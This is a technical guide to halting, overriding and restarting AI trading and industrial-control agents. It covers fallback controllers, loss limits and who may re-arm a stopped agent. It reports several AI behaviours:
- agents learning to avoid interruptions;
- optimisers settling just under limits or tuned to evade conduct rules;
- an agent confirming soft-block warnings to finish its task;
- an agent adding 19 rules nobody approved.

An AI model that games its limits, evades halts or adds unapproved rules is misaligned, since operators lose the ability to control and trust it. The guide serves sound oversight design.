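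The approval record gives a rough idea of how much delay the breaker would add and which rules it might keep out. In the first period, decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, and the slowest took 80.7 hours over a weekend. Such delays may be acceptable for a change of strategy, but a stock order that waited that long would rely on an old price. In the second period, the agent added 19 rules without approval, and the operator removed 11 of them after a median of eight days. Prior approval might have kept some of these out, though a removal doesn't prove that a rule was bad.

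*AllPath* exempts orders that close an option position from its value caps, but not from its daily limit on the number of trades. A burst of purchases could therefore use up the day's allowance and block the sale that would close the position. A separate allowance for closing orders would prevent this.

The exemption for closing orders has to be based on the broker's records, because an order labelled as a close may not be one. If an agent holds 300 shares and sends two orders to sell 300 each, either order alone would close the position, but both would leave the account short 300 shares. The check therefore has to subtract pending sell orders from the shares held.

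### Checking that the halt worked

AllPath's stop-losses were once off for days without anyone noticing. All four live strategies had the status "draft", which excluded them from monitoring, but every page of the interface displayed them normally. The operator found the problem by hand. The interface now marks such strategies "not monitored" and shows the time of the last check.

Two other failures affected orders. In one, the broker's reply indicated success but contained no order number. The program recorded the order as submitted, and five rules that could fire only once were used up on trades that never existed. In the other, the agent sold shares but then couldn't close the related option positions for two and a half hours because a software tool was missing. The log contains 18 failed attempts.

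These cases come from one system whose operator is also an author of the paper, so they can't show how common such faults are. But each fault could disable a halting action that looks correct as written. Cancelling an order is also only a request, and the order may fill before the request arrives.

An operator can guard against this by having the program check that the halt worked. After sending the cancellations, the program retrieves all open orders and positions from the broker and compares them with what should remain. If they don't match within, say, five seconds, it tries again through a second connection and calls a person.

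### When switching off is unsafe

Stopping a control agent may cause harm. If an agent drives a crane trolley along a track, cutting the motor's power would leave the trolley coasting towards the end, so the safe state is a standstill with the brakes on. If an agent controls the cooling in a server room, the safe state is continued cooling under a thermostat.

Control engineers often use the Simplex architecture to respond when a trigger fires. It originated in process control in the 1990s, according to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017). A capable but unproven controller normally runs the plant, and a monitor decides when to switch between it and a simpler controller with known safe behavior.

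The monitor has to switch while the simpler controller can still recover. For the trolley, this means leaving enough track to brake. Let v be the trolley's speed, T the time between checks, a the strongest acceleration the agent can command, and b the braking rate. In the worst case, the agent accelerates until the next check, and the trolley then needs a total distance of:

distance = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/2b

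A trolley that accelerates at 1 metre per second squared, brakes at 0.5 and is checked every 0.1 seconds needs 1.3 metres to stop when it is moving at 1 metre a second. At 2 metres a second it needs 4.6 metres. A fixed trigger 2 metres from the end would fire too late at the higher speed and earlier than necessary at the lower one.

Most plants don't have such a simple formula. Engineers can instead look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that keeps falling while the simpler controller is running. If the function falls from every state where its value is below some level, the controller can recover from all of those states, and the monitor switches before the plant leaves them. These states lie inside the full set from which the controller can recover, so any error in the estimate makes the monitor switch earlier than necessary.

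Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied this method to a pendulum that a neural network had to keep upright. The pendulum falls without control, so an off switch would cause the failure it was meant to prevent. They used limits on speed and on the distance to obstacles for a small rover, whose surroundings are harder to describe in equations. In both experiments, the fallback prevented faults caused by the neural network.

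The network and the fallback ran in two isolated parts of the same chip, and the fallback's part controlled the sensors and motors. A crash or a late command from the network therefore can't stop the fallback, although a chip failure could disable both.

### How far to trust the fallback

Engineers disagree on how much to prove about the fallback in advance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that insists on verifying the fallback and the switching logic, and another that makes no assumptions about the fallback's safety. A simple fallback, such as Auto GCAS's single fixed manoeuvre, is easier to verify.

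Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replacing advance verification with checks during operation. They prove that the design is safe even if both controllers sometimes give unsafe commands. This allows a more capable fallback, but the checks need an accurate model of the controlled system and enough time to run. For most operators, a thermostat or a set of fixed rules with a long service record is probably the better fallback.

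Handing control back to the agent can cause trouble too. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) report in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that the fallback stays in charge permanently in the traditional design, and that switching back had been studied little. Newer designs often return control automatically once the system is stable, but Nesti and colleagues warn that alternating between two controllers can itself make a system unstable.

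A gap between the two switching points reduces this risk. In the earlier cooling example, the thermostat takes over at 32°C. If the agent got control back at 31.9°C, a small disturbance could trigger another handover within minutes. An operator who wants automatic return could require the air to stay below 27°C for 30 minutes, and latch the fallback after a second handover on the same day. The agent would still get control back without anyone finding the cause, so automatic return suits brief disturbances better than faults in the agent.

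### Data-centre cooling

Google's data centres provide an early example of a working fallback. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a system from DeepMind, Google's AI company, that controlled cooling directly, where an earlier version had only made recommendations. Every five minutes, the AI read thousands of sensors and chose new settings. It checked its choices against safety limits set by the data centre's operators, and the local control system then checked them against its own limits.

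If the AI broke a safety limit, the system switched automatically to a neutral state. Staff could also leave AI control at any time, and the site's existing rules would take over. The handover was gradual. For example, if the AI has a valve 70 percent open and the fallback normally starts at 30 percent, an abrupt switch could disturb the whole cooling loop. Starting the fallback at 70 percent and moving slowly avoids this, but the operator has to allow for the time it takes when setting the trigger temperature.

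The fallback has to run on site. At the warming rate of 2°C a minute used earlier, the air could warm by 10°C in the five minutes between two of the AI's decisions, and a lost connection to the cloud could make that interval longer.

Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than it could have used, giving up some energy savings for safety. Savings still averaged around 30 percent. Gamble and Gao don't say how often the system switched to its fallback or whether any handover failed, so their account is better evidence that the design was sensible than that it was safe in practice.

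A false halt costs little when the fallback is good. Suppose cooling costs $10,000 a day under the old rules and the AI saves 30 percent, or $125 an hour. An unnecessary eight-hour handover then costs $1,000 in lost savings. If a correct handover avoids $2 million of damage, switching is justified under the cost rule whenever the probability of failure exceeds 0.05 percent, compared with 1 percent for the trading agent.

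### Current advice for industrial plants

The most detailed recent government advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment.

The agencies advise operators to set thresholds for returning to non-AI systems, for instance when the AI's performance or safety falls too low. Every process that uses AI should be able to revert to traditional automation or manual control. Operators should also add AI failures to their existing safety procedures, including how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments.

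The guidance is voluntary and leaves the thresholds to each operator. It recommends limiting AI's direct control of equipment without a human in the loop, because a problem can grow before staff notice it. Keeping a human in the loop isn't practical for an agent that has to act within seconds, so the automatic fallback matters more for these agents.

Manual control is a reliable fallback only if staff stay in practice, and CISA warns that those who rely heavily on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails. Running the plant without the agent for one shift a month could preserve those skills and would also show whether manual control still works. At the invented plant's energy costs, each eight-hour practice shift would cost about $1,000.

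## Keep the agent from settling just under its limits

A trigger does nothing until the agent crosses its threshold, so an agent can lose money or carry too much risk for months just below it. An agent can end up there in three ways.

| Route | Must the agent know the limit? | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | No | A tuning program keeps the largest position size that never breached the daily limit in testing |
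| Learning from halts | No | An agent trained on last year's record avoids the positions that preceded halts |
| Planning around a disclosed limit | Yes | An agent reads that it can lose another $400 today and sizes its next trade to lose at most $390 |

The trading records may look the same in all three cases, but the cause matters. For example, hiding the threshold does little if the cause is optimisation.

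### Why optimisation ends at the limit

Suppose an agent's expected yearly profit, in thousands of dollars, is 40x − 2x², where x is its position in units of $100,000. Profit is highest at x = 10, a position of $1 million. If the operator caps the position at $600,000, profit is still rising at the cap, so the best permitted position is $600,000. A cap of $1.2 million would change nothing. A limit therefore affects the result only if a profit-maximising agent ends up at that limit.

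This can happen without intent, or even without an AI model. An operator who tests ten position sizes, discards those that breach the limit and keeps the most profitable has done the same optimisation by hand.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed that researchers standardise on a version with explicit limits:

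maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d

Here π is the agent's policy, the rule it uses to choose actions. J_r is its expected total reward, J_c is its expected total cost in unsafe events, and d is a threshold that a person sets. The proposal came with 18 simulated test environments, which OpenAI released in November 2019 as *Safety Gym*.

Lagrangian training methods maximise J_r − λ(J_c − d), where J_r is the expected reward, J_c is the expected cost and d is the cost limit. The penalty weight λ rises while the cost is above d and falls while it is below. If an agent is safer than required, λ keeps falling until the agent takes more risk, so training pushes the cost towards d from both sides.

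Ray and colleagues prefer a limit to a fixed penalty because a designer can't tell beforehand how safe a given penalty will make the agent. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behavior, and if it is too large, the agent may learn nothing. That is a good argument for limits, but an operator who uses one should choose a d that would be acceptable if the agent reached it all the time.

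A limit on expected cost also doesn't distinguish rare severe events from frequent mild ones, as *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) points out. Losing $1,000 every day has the same expected cost as a 1 percent daily chance of losing $100,000.

Models of human fund managers give a similar result. In *The Economics of Hedge Funds*, a manager who faces little risk of liquidation can become risk-seeking and borrow as much as the margin requirement allows.

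### Agents that learn from halts

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a robot that can sort boxes inside a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Sorting earns a reward of 0.6 and carrying earns 1. It rains half the time, and when it does, staff shut the robot down and bring it in. In simplified terms, going outside earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting earns, so the robot learns to stay indoors even though its designers wanted it to go out.

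Whether an agent picks up this bias depends on its learning rule. Two common rules, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate the value of an action from the reward r plus the discounted value of what comes next:

Q-learning: r + γ × value of the best next action

Sarsa: r + γ × value of the next action actually taken

Here γ is the discount on future rewards. Suppose that continuing to hold a large position is worth $100, but half the time a trigger forces the agent to close it, and closing is worth nothing. A small position is worth $70 and never causes a halt. If we ignore r and the discount, Q-learning values the large position at $100, because holding is still the best next action. Sarsa includes the forced closures in its average, so it values the large position at $50 and learns to choose the small one.

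Orseau and Armstrong call an agent safely interruptible if it learns to act as though it won't be interrupted again. They prove that Q-learning has this property under certain conditions, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models, lack the property, though a simple change can sometimes fix that.

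The proof doesn't carry over easily to a live trading account. It assumes the agent can get from any state to any other, which isn't true of an account that has lost everything. It also requires the agent to keep exploring, which means ignoring some halts, though fewer and fewer over time. An operator can allow that in a simulator but not with a hard loss limit.

Safe interruptibility also has a drawback. The robot keeps going out in the rain, and a trading agent would keep taking positions that lead to halts. The agent can still learn from its losses, but not from the cost of the halt, which was $20,000 in the earlier example. When an operator runs several learning agents, interruptions can also change the joint policy that the group learns. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to that case.

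Orseau and Armstrong warn that deleting the halts from the training data is also likely to introduce a bias. Suppose a strategy gains 0.1 percent on 95 days out of 100 and hits a 2 percent loss limit on the other five. It loses about 0.5 percent in total, but with the five halted days removed, the record shows a gain of 9.5 percent.

An agent can also learn from halts without retraining if it reads its own history. *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions* (Naja, Odtallah and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents whose language model can look up its past trades and results and is prompted to use them. Reconciliation jobs, events at the exchange or the end of a run closed 12.3 percent of the positions. If the history doesn't label such exits, the model may treat them as results of its strategy.

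### Agents that know their limits

Some operators tell the agent its limits. Agentic Trading's *Risk Controls*, the documentation of a platform for language-model traders, describes a prompt that lists the position caps, the halt thresholds, the current drawdown and the day's profit or loss. The prompt also gives the result of the agent's last order and, if the order was rejected, the rule it broke. The stated reason is that the agent can then size its orders correctly the first time.

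Separate code enforces the caps, so the agent can't exceed them by misreading the prompt. But it could still plan a loss just inside the daily limit. By default, the platform halts an agent after a 5 percent loss in a day or a 15 percent fall from the account's highest value. An agent that lost 4.9 percent a day would stay within the daily limit but breach the 15 percent limit on the fourth day.

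### Cutting risk or gambling near a stop

Finance theory gives two opposite predictions of how an agent behaves as it approaches a stop. Grossman and Zhou (1993) solved for the best strategy of an investor who must never fall more than a set percentage below the account's peak. *The Kelly growth optimal strategy with a stop-loss rule* (2013) states the result for an investor who wants the fastest long-run growth:

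position = K × (account value − value at which the limit fires)

K is the multiple of the account that the investor would hold with no drawdown limit. With K = 2, an investor with a $100,000 account would hold $200,000. A 10 percent drawdown limit cuts this position to $20,000 at the peak, $10,000 when the account has fallen to $95,000, and $2,000 at $91,000.

The position cap given earlier for surviving an overnight fall has the same form, with 1 / worst fall in place of K. Grossman and Zhou's rule assumes continuous trading, and *On Control of Drawdown* notes that the rule is no longer optimal when the investor can trade only at intervals. Both the cap and the rule can leave an agent near its limit for a long time, but only with small positions, which is much less dangerous than holding a large position there.

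A decision-maker who doesn't bear the full loss may gamble. *Incentive Contracts and Hedge Fund Management* (Hodder and Jackwerth, 2004) models a manager whose fund closes if it falls to half its high-water mark, a benchmark based on its past peak. The manager earns only a fee based on the fund's value and can rebalance about once a day for three months. Without the closure rule, the best choice would be to hold risky investments worth twice the fund.

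| Fund value | Time | Risky investments, as a multiple of the fund |
|---|---|---|
| Well above the closure level | Any | 2 |
| A few percent above it | Last two months | More than 2 |
| Just above it | Earlier in the period | Close to 0 |
| Just above it | Just before the end | 10, the most the model allows |

Early on, the manager has reason to be cautious because closure would remove the chance to recover. Near the end, the manager has little left to lose and a large bet might still succeed, so there is more reason to gamble. Reducing the manager's payment on closure by as little as 3 percent can eliminate the gambling. If the manager owns a tenth of the fund as well as earning the usual performance fee, the gambling near the closure level almost disappears.

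In the published version, by Jackwerth and Hodder (2007), the manager decides when to close the fund. With that choice, the manager takes more risk as the fund approaches closure, and this effect remains strong even when the manager plans over several years.

A trading agent's reward can favor bad bets near a loss limit. Suppose the agent can lose another $1,000 before the daily halt, and it finds a bet that wins $3,000 or loses $5,000 with equal probability. The bet loses $1,000 on average. But if the agent's reward counts losses only up to the halt, the bet appears to gain $1,000 on average.

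A penalty for each halt would discourage this bet, but it would also teach the agent to avoid halts, which is the bias Orseau and Armstrong tried to remove. It is better to count the whole loss in the reward, including any loss during the halt, and not penalize the halt itself.

### What trading records show

The best-known evidence of bunching at a threshold comes from hedge fund managers. In *Do Hedge Fund Managers Misreport Returns?*, Bollen and Pool (2009) found that hedge funds reported far more small monthly gains than small losses. The gap was absent in funds that held easily traded assets and in the three months before an audit. Trading skill would not explain that pattern, so Bollen and Pool concluded that some managers probably avoid reporting losses. A trading agent can't hide losses this way if the operator values its account from the broker's records, although the staff who choose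 the measure might.

Naja and colleagues provide data on four AI agents, but they work for Hygentra AI, which runs the agents and markets a trading platform to investors and brokers. They analysed 2,627 positions closed between February and August 2026. Real orders made up 18 percent, and the rest were simulated trades at live prices.

The agents declared a stop when opening each position, and 97.5 percent of their total losses fell within those stops. The median losing trade lost exactly the declared amount, and only 1.5 percent of losing trades lost more than 1.5 times that amount. The agents' choices didn't cause this bunching. A separate trading engine closes a position when the price reaches the stop, so losses cluster there if the engine works.

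The figure is also weak evidence that the limits were sensible, because the model proposes its own stop within a framework that people configure. An agent that proposed a wider stop could lose more and still score 100 percent. Simulated trades are also easier to close at the intended price than real ones.

The controls failed twice. A configuration change switched off the engine's stops and profit targets from 13 to 25 August. Earlier in the year, one run exceeded its limit of five positions for 28 days, reaching seven, which suggests that the code did not enforce the limit for that run.

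Naja and colleagues also looked for signs of gambling after losses and found that the agents didn't widen their stops or trade more often. But about 89 percent of the records lack a position size, and an agent that doubled its stake while keeping a 1 percent stop would have passed both tests. The missing sizes also make it impossible to calculate account drawdowns, so the study can't show whether an agent stayed just under an account limit.

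One of the four agents shows how losses can build up inside a limit. It made 1,507 trades, kept 95.7 percent of its losses within its stops, and still lost an average of 0.043 percent a trade after fees. If its stops had worked perfectly, it would still have lost an average of 0.023 percent a trade.

The claim that deployed trading agents settle just under their limits is therefore an inference from theory, simulation and human behavior. The simulated evidence is fairly direct. In the TradeGauntlet study, a search tuned manipulative schedules against the conduct rules, and the tuned schedules never triggered those rules. But the search was optimizing for evasion, while a trading agent normally optimizes for profit.

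### Limits over several periods

An agent that loses 1.9 percent a day stays within a 2 percent daily limit but loses 32 percent of its account in 20 days (0.981²⁰ = 0.68).

The obvious remedy is to add limits over longer periods. If daily results are independent, volatility grows with the square root of time, so a 2 percent daily limit corresponds to about 4.5 percent over five days and 8.9 percent over 20. The table shows when each of these limits, and the 13.2 percent trailing limit chosen earlier, would stop this agent.

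| Limit | Day on which it fires | Loss by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2% in one day | Never | – |
| 4.5% in five days | 3 | 5.6% |
| 8.9% in 20 days | 5 | 9.1% |
| 13.2% below the peak | 8 | 14.2% |

The extra limits add few false halts. For a healthy agent with a Sharpe ratio of 1, 10 percent volatility and normally distributed returns, the daily limit alone causes about one false halt every six years. Adding the five-day and 20-day limits raises this to at most one every three years, though fat tails would make false halts more frequent in both cases.

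But an agent can also settle just under a 20-day limit. If it lost 0.46 percent a day, it would stay just inside the 20-day limit of 8.9 percent and lose more than two-thirds of its account in a year. The trailing limit would stop the agent after about six weeks, because that limit has no time window after which old losses stop counting. An operator therefore needs at least one limit that never resets by itself.

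Separate limits for each agent don't cap their combined position. Agentic Trading gives the example of two agents that each hold Bitcoin worth 10 percent of the account. Both may be within their limits, but the account has 20 percent in Bitcoin, and the platform leaves it to the customer to notice. A cap on the combined position would limit that total.

### Limits on possible loss

Suppose a strategy gains 0.06 percent on a normal day and has a 1-in-500 chance each day of losing 40 percent. The chance that it runs for 250 days without the loss is:

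(499/500)²⁵⁰ = 0.61

In that case its record shows a 16 percent gain and no drawdown, even though the strategy loses money on average. No limit on past losses can help, because the first loss is already 40 percent.

Optimisation makes this worse. If an operator tests ten such strategies on separate years of data, about six will have a perfect record, and a search for profit under a drawdown limit will select them over strategies whose risk shows up as ordinary losses. The operator would have to watch a strategy for about 1,500 trading days, or six years, without a large loss to show with 95 percent confidence that the daily chance of one is below 1 in 500.

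The operator can instead limit what the agent could lose in a specified scenario, such as a 20 percent overnight fall in the share price. If the scenario would cost 40 percent of the account and the operator can tolerate 10 percent, the agent has to cut its position to a quarter of its size. The gain in a good year then drops from 16 percent to just under 4 percent. This drop overstates what the operator gives up, because much of the apparent profit was payment for a risk that had not yet led to a loss.

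Ray and colleagues list two alternatives to a limit on expected cost. The first limits the probability of exceeding a given cost. This strategy would satisfy a rule that the agent may lose more than 2 percent on at most one day in a hundred, because its large loss comes on only one day in 500. The second limits the average cost in the worst outcomes. The strategy loses about 8 percent on average over the worst 1 percent of its days, so it would fail a 2 percent limit of this kind. However, the operator has to calculate that average from scenarios, because a record without the large loss would show no problem.

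Scenario limits cover only the scenarios on the list. An optimiser may also favour positions that do well in those scenarios and badly in others, so the operator should add new scenarios from time to time and keep a plain cap on total exposure.

### Hidden and varied thresholds

Hiding limits from an agent keeps it from planning precisely around them. But hiding the position caps would cause more rejected orders, and an agent that sees its rejections and halts will gradually learn roughly where the limits are. Staff still need to be able to see every limit, which Knight Capital's staff could not do.

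Varying the threshold makes it harder for an agent to settle just below it. Suppose the operator draws each day's loss limit uniformly at random from between 1.5 and 2.5 percent. An agent that loses 1.9 percent a day then has a 40 percent chance of exceeding the limit each day and runs for 2.5 days on average before being stopped.

| Daily loss limit | False halts a year | Largest daily loss that never causes a halt |
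|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 2% | 0.16 | Just under 2% |
| Random, 1.5% to 2.5% | 0.39 | Just under 1.5% |
| Fixed at 1.5% | 1.9 | Just under 1.5% |

These figures use the same healthy agent as before. The random limit causes about two and a half times as many false halts as the fixed 2 percent limit, even though it also averages 2 percent, because small losses are much more common than large ones. It still causes far fewer false halts than a fixed limit of 1.5 percent. The highest value in the range must satisfy the tolerable-loss formula, so an operator whose formula gives 2 percent can only vary the limit downwards.

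A random limit would not stop an optimiser from accepting some chance of a halt in return for more profit, nor does it protect against a rare 40 percent loss. A simpler option is for the operator to tell the agent to stay within 1.5 percent but halt it only at 2 percent. If the agent settles just under the limit it was given, it still has some room before the halt, although the operator gives up the profit that the extra risk might have earned.

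### Testing for bunching

An operator can check for bunching by comparing the number of results just inside a limit with the number slightly further from it. For a 2 percent daily loss limit, the two bands could be losses of 1.8 to 2 percent and 1.6 to 1.8 percent. Larger losses are normally rarer, so the band next to the limit should contain fewer days. Even if a day were equally likely to fall in either band, the probability of at least eight out of nine days falling in the band next to the limit would be no more than 2 percent.

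This test is too slow to protect the account. The healthy agent in the earlier examples loses between 1.6 and 2 percent only about once a year, but eight days of 1.9 percent losses would lose 14 percent of the account, and the limits over several periods would have triggered long before then. The test is more useful for exposure or order size, where an agent can stay at its cap for months without losing anything. Readings taken minutes apart are not independent, so it is safer to base the calculation on one reading a day.

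Bunching also has harmless causes. A working stop produces it, as in the Hygentra data, so the operator should first remove the trades that a stop closed. An agent that follows Grossman and Zhou's rule may also stay close to its drawdown limit with very small positions. Bunching should therefore lead to a review, not a halt. The reviewer could check whether exposure rises or falls as the agent approaches the limit, and whether the bunching moves when the operator changes the limit. If the bunching moves with the limit, the limit is shaping the agent's behavior, and the operator has to decide whether the agent can safely stay near the new limit every day.

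## Decide who may override a stop and who may restart the agent

Many automatic halts will be false alarms, so someone will eventually want to let a halted agent resume. The operator should decide in advance who may do that, because the person at the screen during a halt is often the one whose results it hurts.

Four powers are involved. The holders in the table are suggestions for a small trading firm.

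| Power | What it allows | Example | Who might hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Halting the agent by hand | A trader disconnects an agent whose orders look odd | Anyone on duty |
| Override | Letting the agent act although a trigger has fired or would fire | One order above the size cap goes through | A named risk manager, for one order at a time |
| Re-arm | Returning a fired trigger to service and restarting the agent | The agent resumes after a frozen price feed | Two people, after a review |
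| Change the threshold | Altering when the trigger will fire in future | The daily loss limit goes from 2 to 3 percent | Risk staff at a scheduled review, never during a halt |

Permission to raise a limit or re-arm a trigger can have the same effect as permission to override a stop. A trader who can't get an override may ask for a higher limit instead, and someone who can re-arm a trigger as often as they like doesn't need an override. If each restart brings a fresh 2 percent loss allowance, an agent that restarts four times in a day can lose 9.6 percent. A latch such as AllPath's, which only a person can reset, is little help if that person resets it without finding out why it fired.

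An agent can have the power to stop itself wherever a halt is harmless, but it should have none of the other three.

### Easy to stop, hard to restart

A simple arrangement lets either of two people stop the agent but requires both to restart it. Suppose each can respond within a minute 90 percent of the time. At least one will then be available 99 percent of the time, but both will be available only 81 percent of the time. If each would wrongly approve restarting a faulty agent one time in ten, both would do so only one time in a hundred, provided the second person makes their own checks rather than relying on the first person's conclusion.

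The cost rule can also show how thorough the review has to be. In the earlier example, an alarm has an 8.7 percent chance of being genuine, and halting is worthwhile when the probability of failure is above about 1 percent. Assume that keeping the agent halted for longer would cost as much as the original halt, so the same 1 percent limit applies to the restart. If a reviewer finds 90 percent of real faults, never reports a false one, and finds nothing this time, the probability that the agent is faulty falls to:

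0.087 × 0.1 / (0.087 × 0.1 + 0.913) = 0.9%

This is just low enough to restart. After a quicker review that finds 80 percent of faults, the probability would be 1.9 percent, so the agent should stay off.

The main argument against making restarts hard is that every false halt lasts longer. In the earlier estimate, $12,000 of the $20,000 cost of a false halt came from lost profit and from price moves against unhedged positions. If a slower review doubles those losses, a false halt costs $32,000 and the limit in the cost rule rises from 1 to 1.6 percent.

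A difficult restart process can also discourage people from stopping the agent. A trader who expects a day of paperwork may wait for more evidence while the agent keeps losing money. To reduce this problem, an operator could let one other person approve the restart after a short check if someone stopped the agent on a suspicion and no trigger had fired. The operator could also restart the agent in two stages, with the first allowing only orders that reduce or hedge existing positions.

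When halting the agent is dangerous, waiting for a second person to approve a restart may do more harm than the agent would. In the cooling example, a thermostat takes over at 32°C and the servers tolerate 38°C. If the thermostat fails at 32°C and the air warms by 2°C a minute, staff have three minutes to act. The shift engineer therefore needs the power to restart the agent without a second approval. That override could expire after 15 minutes, apply only to the temperature trigger, and automatically call a second engineer. But if a tripwire caused the halt, such as a connection to an unapproved server, the agent may be the source of the danger, and manual control is safer.

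### What trading rules require

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) applies to investment firms that trade by algorithm and covers all four powers to some extent.

| Power | What the regulation requires |
|---|---|
| Stop | The firm can immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues (Article 12) |
| Override | An order that the firm's own controls have blocked may go through only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances, after risk management has checked it and a designated individual has authorised it (Article 15) |
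| Re-arm | A strategy that has executed a preset number of times switches off until a designated staff member re-enables it (Article 15) |
| Change the threshold | A firm that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must be the only one able to change the limits on their orders (Article 20) |

The regulation also prevents traders from having sole control over stopping an algorithm. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be in contact at all times with someone who does. Both the trader in charge and an independent risk function must monitor the algorithm in real time, and the risk staff must not report to the trader. To cancel the right orders, the firm has to know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each one.

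The kill function in Article 12 only cancels orders, so positions stay open. A separate article requires firms to plan how to manage those positions and to be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorderly trading.

Monitoring systems must produce alerts within five seconds. At Knight's average rate, a firm would lose about $850,000 in that time, before anyone had read the alert. The regulation therefore also requires controls that act on orders before they reach the market, including price limits and caps on the value and size of each order.

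The main development of 2026 is *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) from ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, which draws on a 2024 review of these controls by national authorities. It distinguishes hard blocks, which stop an order automatically, from soft blocks, which only warn the trader. Hard blocks are mandatory and soft blocks strongly recommended, according to *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a summary by the law firm CMS. The briefing isn't binding, but it addresses who should set a firm's own limits, which the regulation barely covers. Under the briefing, trading, risk, compliance and IT staff should set the limits together, document their method with data, and revise the limits periodically.

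In the United States, the market access rule that the SEC enforced against Knight (Rule 15c3-5) requires brokers to keep their risk controls under their "direct and exclusive control". The main exception lets a broker assign certain regulatory checks, by written contract, to a customer that is also a registered broker-dealer. So neither a customer nor the customer's agent can loosen the broker's limits. But the broker sets those limits to protect itself and the market, so they may be far too loose to protect a $5,000 account.

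### What the EU AI Act adds

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override their output and interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state. The article doesn't specify who may restart the system.

Trading isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses. Its financial entries cover credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance. Control agents are more likely to be covered, because the list includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, in road traffic, and in critical digital infrastructure. An agent that only saves energy in an office building would probably not be covered.

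Operators also have more time to comply than the Act originally allowed. According to the National Law Review, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026. It postponed the duties for listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products already covered by their own safety laws from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one trader

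On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading firm wanted to sell a $58 million basket of shares but typed the amount into the wrong field and created a $444 billion basket. Two UK regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), described what happened next in final notices published in May 2024.

Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm meant to sell it over the rest of the day, and $1.4 billion of shares were sold on European exchanges before the trader cancelled the order. A pop-up had listed 711 warnings, but the trader could see only the first 18 lines without scrolling and could dismiss the whole list without reading the rest. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

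The FCA criticised the lack of a hard block that would have rejected the whole basket. Even a $1 billion cap on the basket's total value, 17 times the intended sale, would have stopped the actual order, which was more than 400 times the cap.

The trader could, in effect, override warnings about their own order. The procedure in Article 15, which the UK kept after leaving the EU, would have required two other checks, but it applies only to orders that a control has blocked. A soft block lets the order through once the trader confirms it, so nobody else has to review it.

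Soft blocks are even weaker for AI agents. An agent that receives a warning as text can confirm the order in its next message, and it may do so every time if confirming lets it complete its task. An operator should either send the warning to a person and hold the order until that person answers, or replace the soft block with a hard block.

### JPMorgan: changing the measure instead of the limit

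In 2012, JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk that companies fail to pay their debts. A US Senate subcommittee reported in *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (March 2013) that the office had breached its risk limits and advisory levels more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012. The breaches did not halt trading automatically, and managers mostly allowed the positions to keep growing.

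One of the limits was on value at risk, an estimate of the loss that a portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. In January, the office's trades pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million, and senior managers temporarily raised the limit to $140 million. Later that month, the bank approved a new model for the office's value at risk, which the office had developed itself. The new model cut the office's estimate by about half overnight and ended the breach.

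In May the bank went back to the old model, which raised the office's average value at risk for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

Halving a risk estimate has the same effect as doubling the limit, so an operator should treat any change to the measured quantity as a change of threshold. This includes a new volatility estimate, a different price source or a longer averaging period. Such a change can be legitimate, since the old model may have been too cautious. The people whose agent is over its limit can propose it, but someone else should approve it. It also helps to run the old and new measures side by side for a few months and halt the agent on whichever is stricter.

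### How false halts loosen a limit

A series of small changes that each seem reasonable can also make a limit too loose. Take the agent whose busiest hour averages 100 orders when it is healthy and 160 when it has a software fault. The operator first sets the threshold at 140, and the staff raise it by five after each false halt.

| Threshold | Average time until staff reach it | False halts a year at this threshold | Chance of missing the fault on its first day |
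|---|---|---|---|
| 140 | – | 5.7 | 16% |
| 150 | 6 months | 1.6 | 31% |
| 160 | 2.5 years | 0.3 | 50% |

If each day the trigger misses the fault costs $2 million, the drift from 140 to 160 roughly quadruples the yearly cost.

The staff may see little sign of this as it happens. Reaching 150 takes two false halts. With one fault a year on average, there is a 61 percent chance that no fault occurs in those six months, in which case the staff's only evidence is that the trigger was wrong twice.

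The best protection is to write down the expected number of false halts when setting the threshold. At a threshold of 140, the operator should expect five or six a year, so two in six months is no reason to change it. Eleven or more in a year would justify a review, because that would happen only about 3 percent of the time if the threshold were working as planned.

A review could ask staff to do the following before they loosen a limit:

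- replay past failures, and some invented ones, at the proposed threshold
- estimate the cost of both errors at the old and new settings
- look for a cause that they could fix, such as an unreliable price feed
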